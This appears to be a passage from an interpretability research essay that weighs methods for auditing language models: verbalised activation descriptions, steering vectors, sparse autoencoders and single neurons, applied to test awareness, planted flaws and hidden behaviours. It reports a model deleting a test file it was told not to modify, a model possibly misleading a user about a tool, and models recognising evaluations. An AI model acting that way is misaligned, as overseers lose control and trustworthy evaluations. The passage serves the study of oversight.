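The training data are the most independent check in the table, because inspecting them doesn't involve activations. They explain why the model switched languages but don't establish that it had formed a belief about the user, since a model about to write in Russian would represent Russian with or without such a belief.

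In the tool case, attribution supports the claim that the model had calculated the answer in advance, but it doesn't establish whether the model meant to mislead the user about the tool. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

The researchers acknowledge that the vector in the couplet experiment may just promote the word "mouse", because it was made from a description containing that word. The reward experiment avoids this problem, but the model always gave an odd number without the reward instruction. A vector that merely erased the information about the reward would therefore have the same effect as one that represented a penalty for even numbers. Asking for any whole number would separate these explanations, because erasing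 the reward should return the model to its usual mix of odd and even numbers, while a penalty for even numbers should push it towards odd ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied which statements to trust. Statements about the general theme of a text were true more often than statements about specific details, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at several token positions. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was noisy. All these checks use claims that a reader can compare with the text, which isn't possible for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

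The researchers therefore tested whether such claims appeared where expected. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any token indicated awareness of an evaluation. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted, and both were about designing evaluations. If each description had even a 1 percent chance of wrongly indicating this awareness, and errors were independent, about 39 percent of transcripts would have been counted. The rate was higher on actual tests and fell when the researchers made them more realistic.

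The verbaliser might still infer that a scene is a test when the audited model did not, since it starts as a copy of a model that is good at recognising tests. For example, it could make this inference from an activation that encodes a shopping assistant on a darknet market and a customer who wants enriched uranium. More realistic scenes would make this inference less common too, so that result can't show whether the audited model or only the verbaliser recognised the test.

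A model with a planted flaw provides a firmer test because the researchers know what causes its misbehaviour. Automated auditors with access to these descriptions found the cause more often than auditors with the baseline tools. This supports using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, since an auditor can benefit from them even if some are false.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they would make different mistakes. Suppose that the model suspects it is being tested in 1 percent of turns, and that each of two detectors flags 80 percent of those turns and 10 percent of the others. A flag from one detector raises the probability of suspicion from 1 to 7.5 percent. Flags from both raise it to 39 percent if their errors are independent. If the two detectors always give the same answer, the probability stays at 7.5 percent.

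Detectors of test awareness could easily share errors, because language models write both the synthetic prompts used to derive the vectors and many of the scenarios in the safety tests. A vector and a verbaliser could both respond to the artificial style of this text rather than to test awareness.

Disagreement between methods also has to count as evidence. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 percent of tokens, but the researchers found no sparse autoencoder latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that the dictionary was too small to contain the latent. This may be right, but if finding a matching latent would have supported the descriptions, not finding one should count at least slightly against them. Anthropic didn't test whether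 this apparent awareness affected what the model did.

Published cases are also likely to be the ones where the methods produced a clear explanation. An auditor could reduce this bias by choosing transcripts at random, writing down what each method predicts before running the others, and reporting failures.

### Reading directions from the weights

Single neurons offer a check that doesn't depend on contrastive prompts. An MLP block adds

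$$\sum_i a_i w_i$$

to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed column of the block's output matrix. The researcher can read $w_i$ directly from the model's weights, so this direction has no sampling error and no confounds from prompts. She still has to find out what it means.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons look confusing partly because researchers label them by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which its automatic label doesn't mention. Its activations are negative when it does this, so steering with $+w_i$ would push the model away from "John". Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off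 or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. It is therefore less informative than tests of what a particular description predicts.

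Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran three such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- **Detection.** A language model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This is an easy comparison, because a description that was too broad, such as "American places" for a neuron about Colorado, could also do well.
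- **Simulation.** The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. The test is more demanding because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the model.
- **Writing new inputs.** From the description alone, a language model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description captures something that makes the neuron fire, but not that nothing else does.

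In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained methods in open-weight models. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them, their automatic descriptions and the words their output vectors promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as with trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A researcher without labels therefore loses some accuracy in detection but apparently little in steering, although the results depend on the quality of the descriptions instead of the quality of the prompts.

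An exact output vector is also not the same as a concept's direction, because one concept may involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

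A model that uses a small share of its neurons may still use a large number of them. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's selectively used MLP blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token because it has far more of them. In a large model, switching off one well-understood neuron may therefore change very little, and auditors will often have to test neurons in groups.
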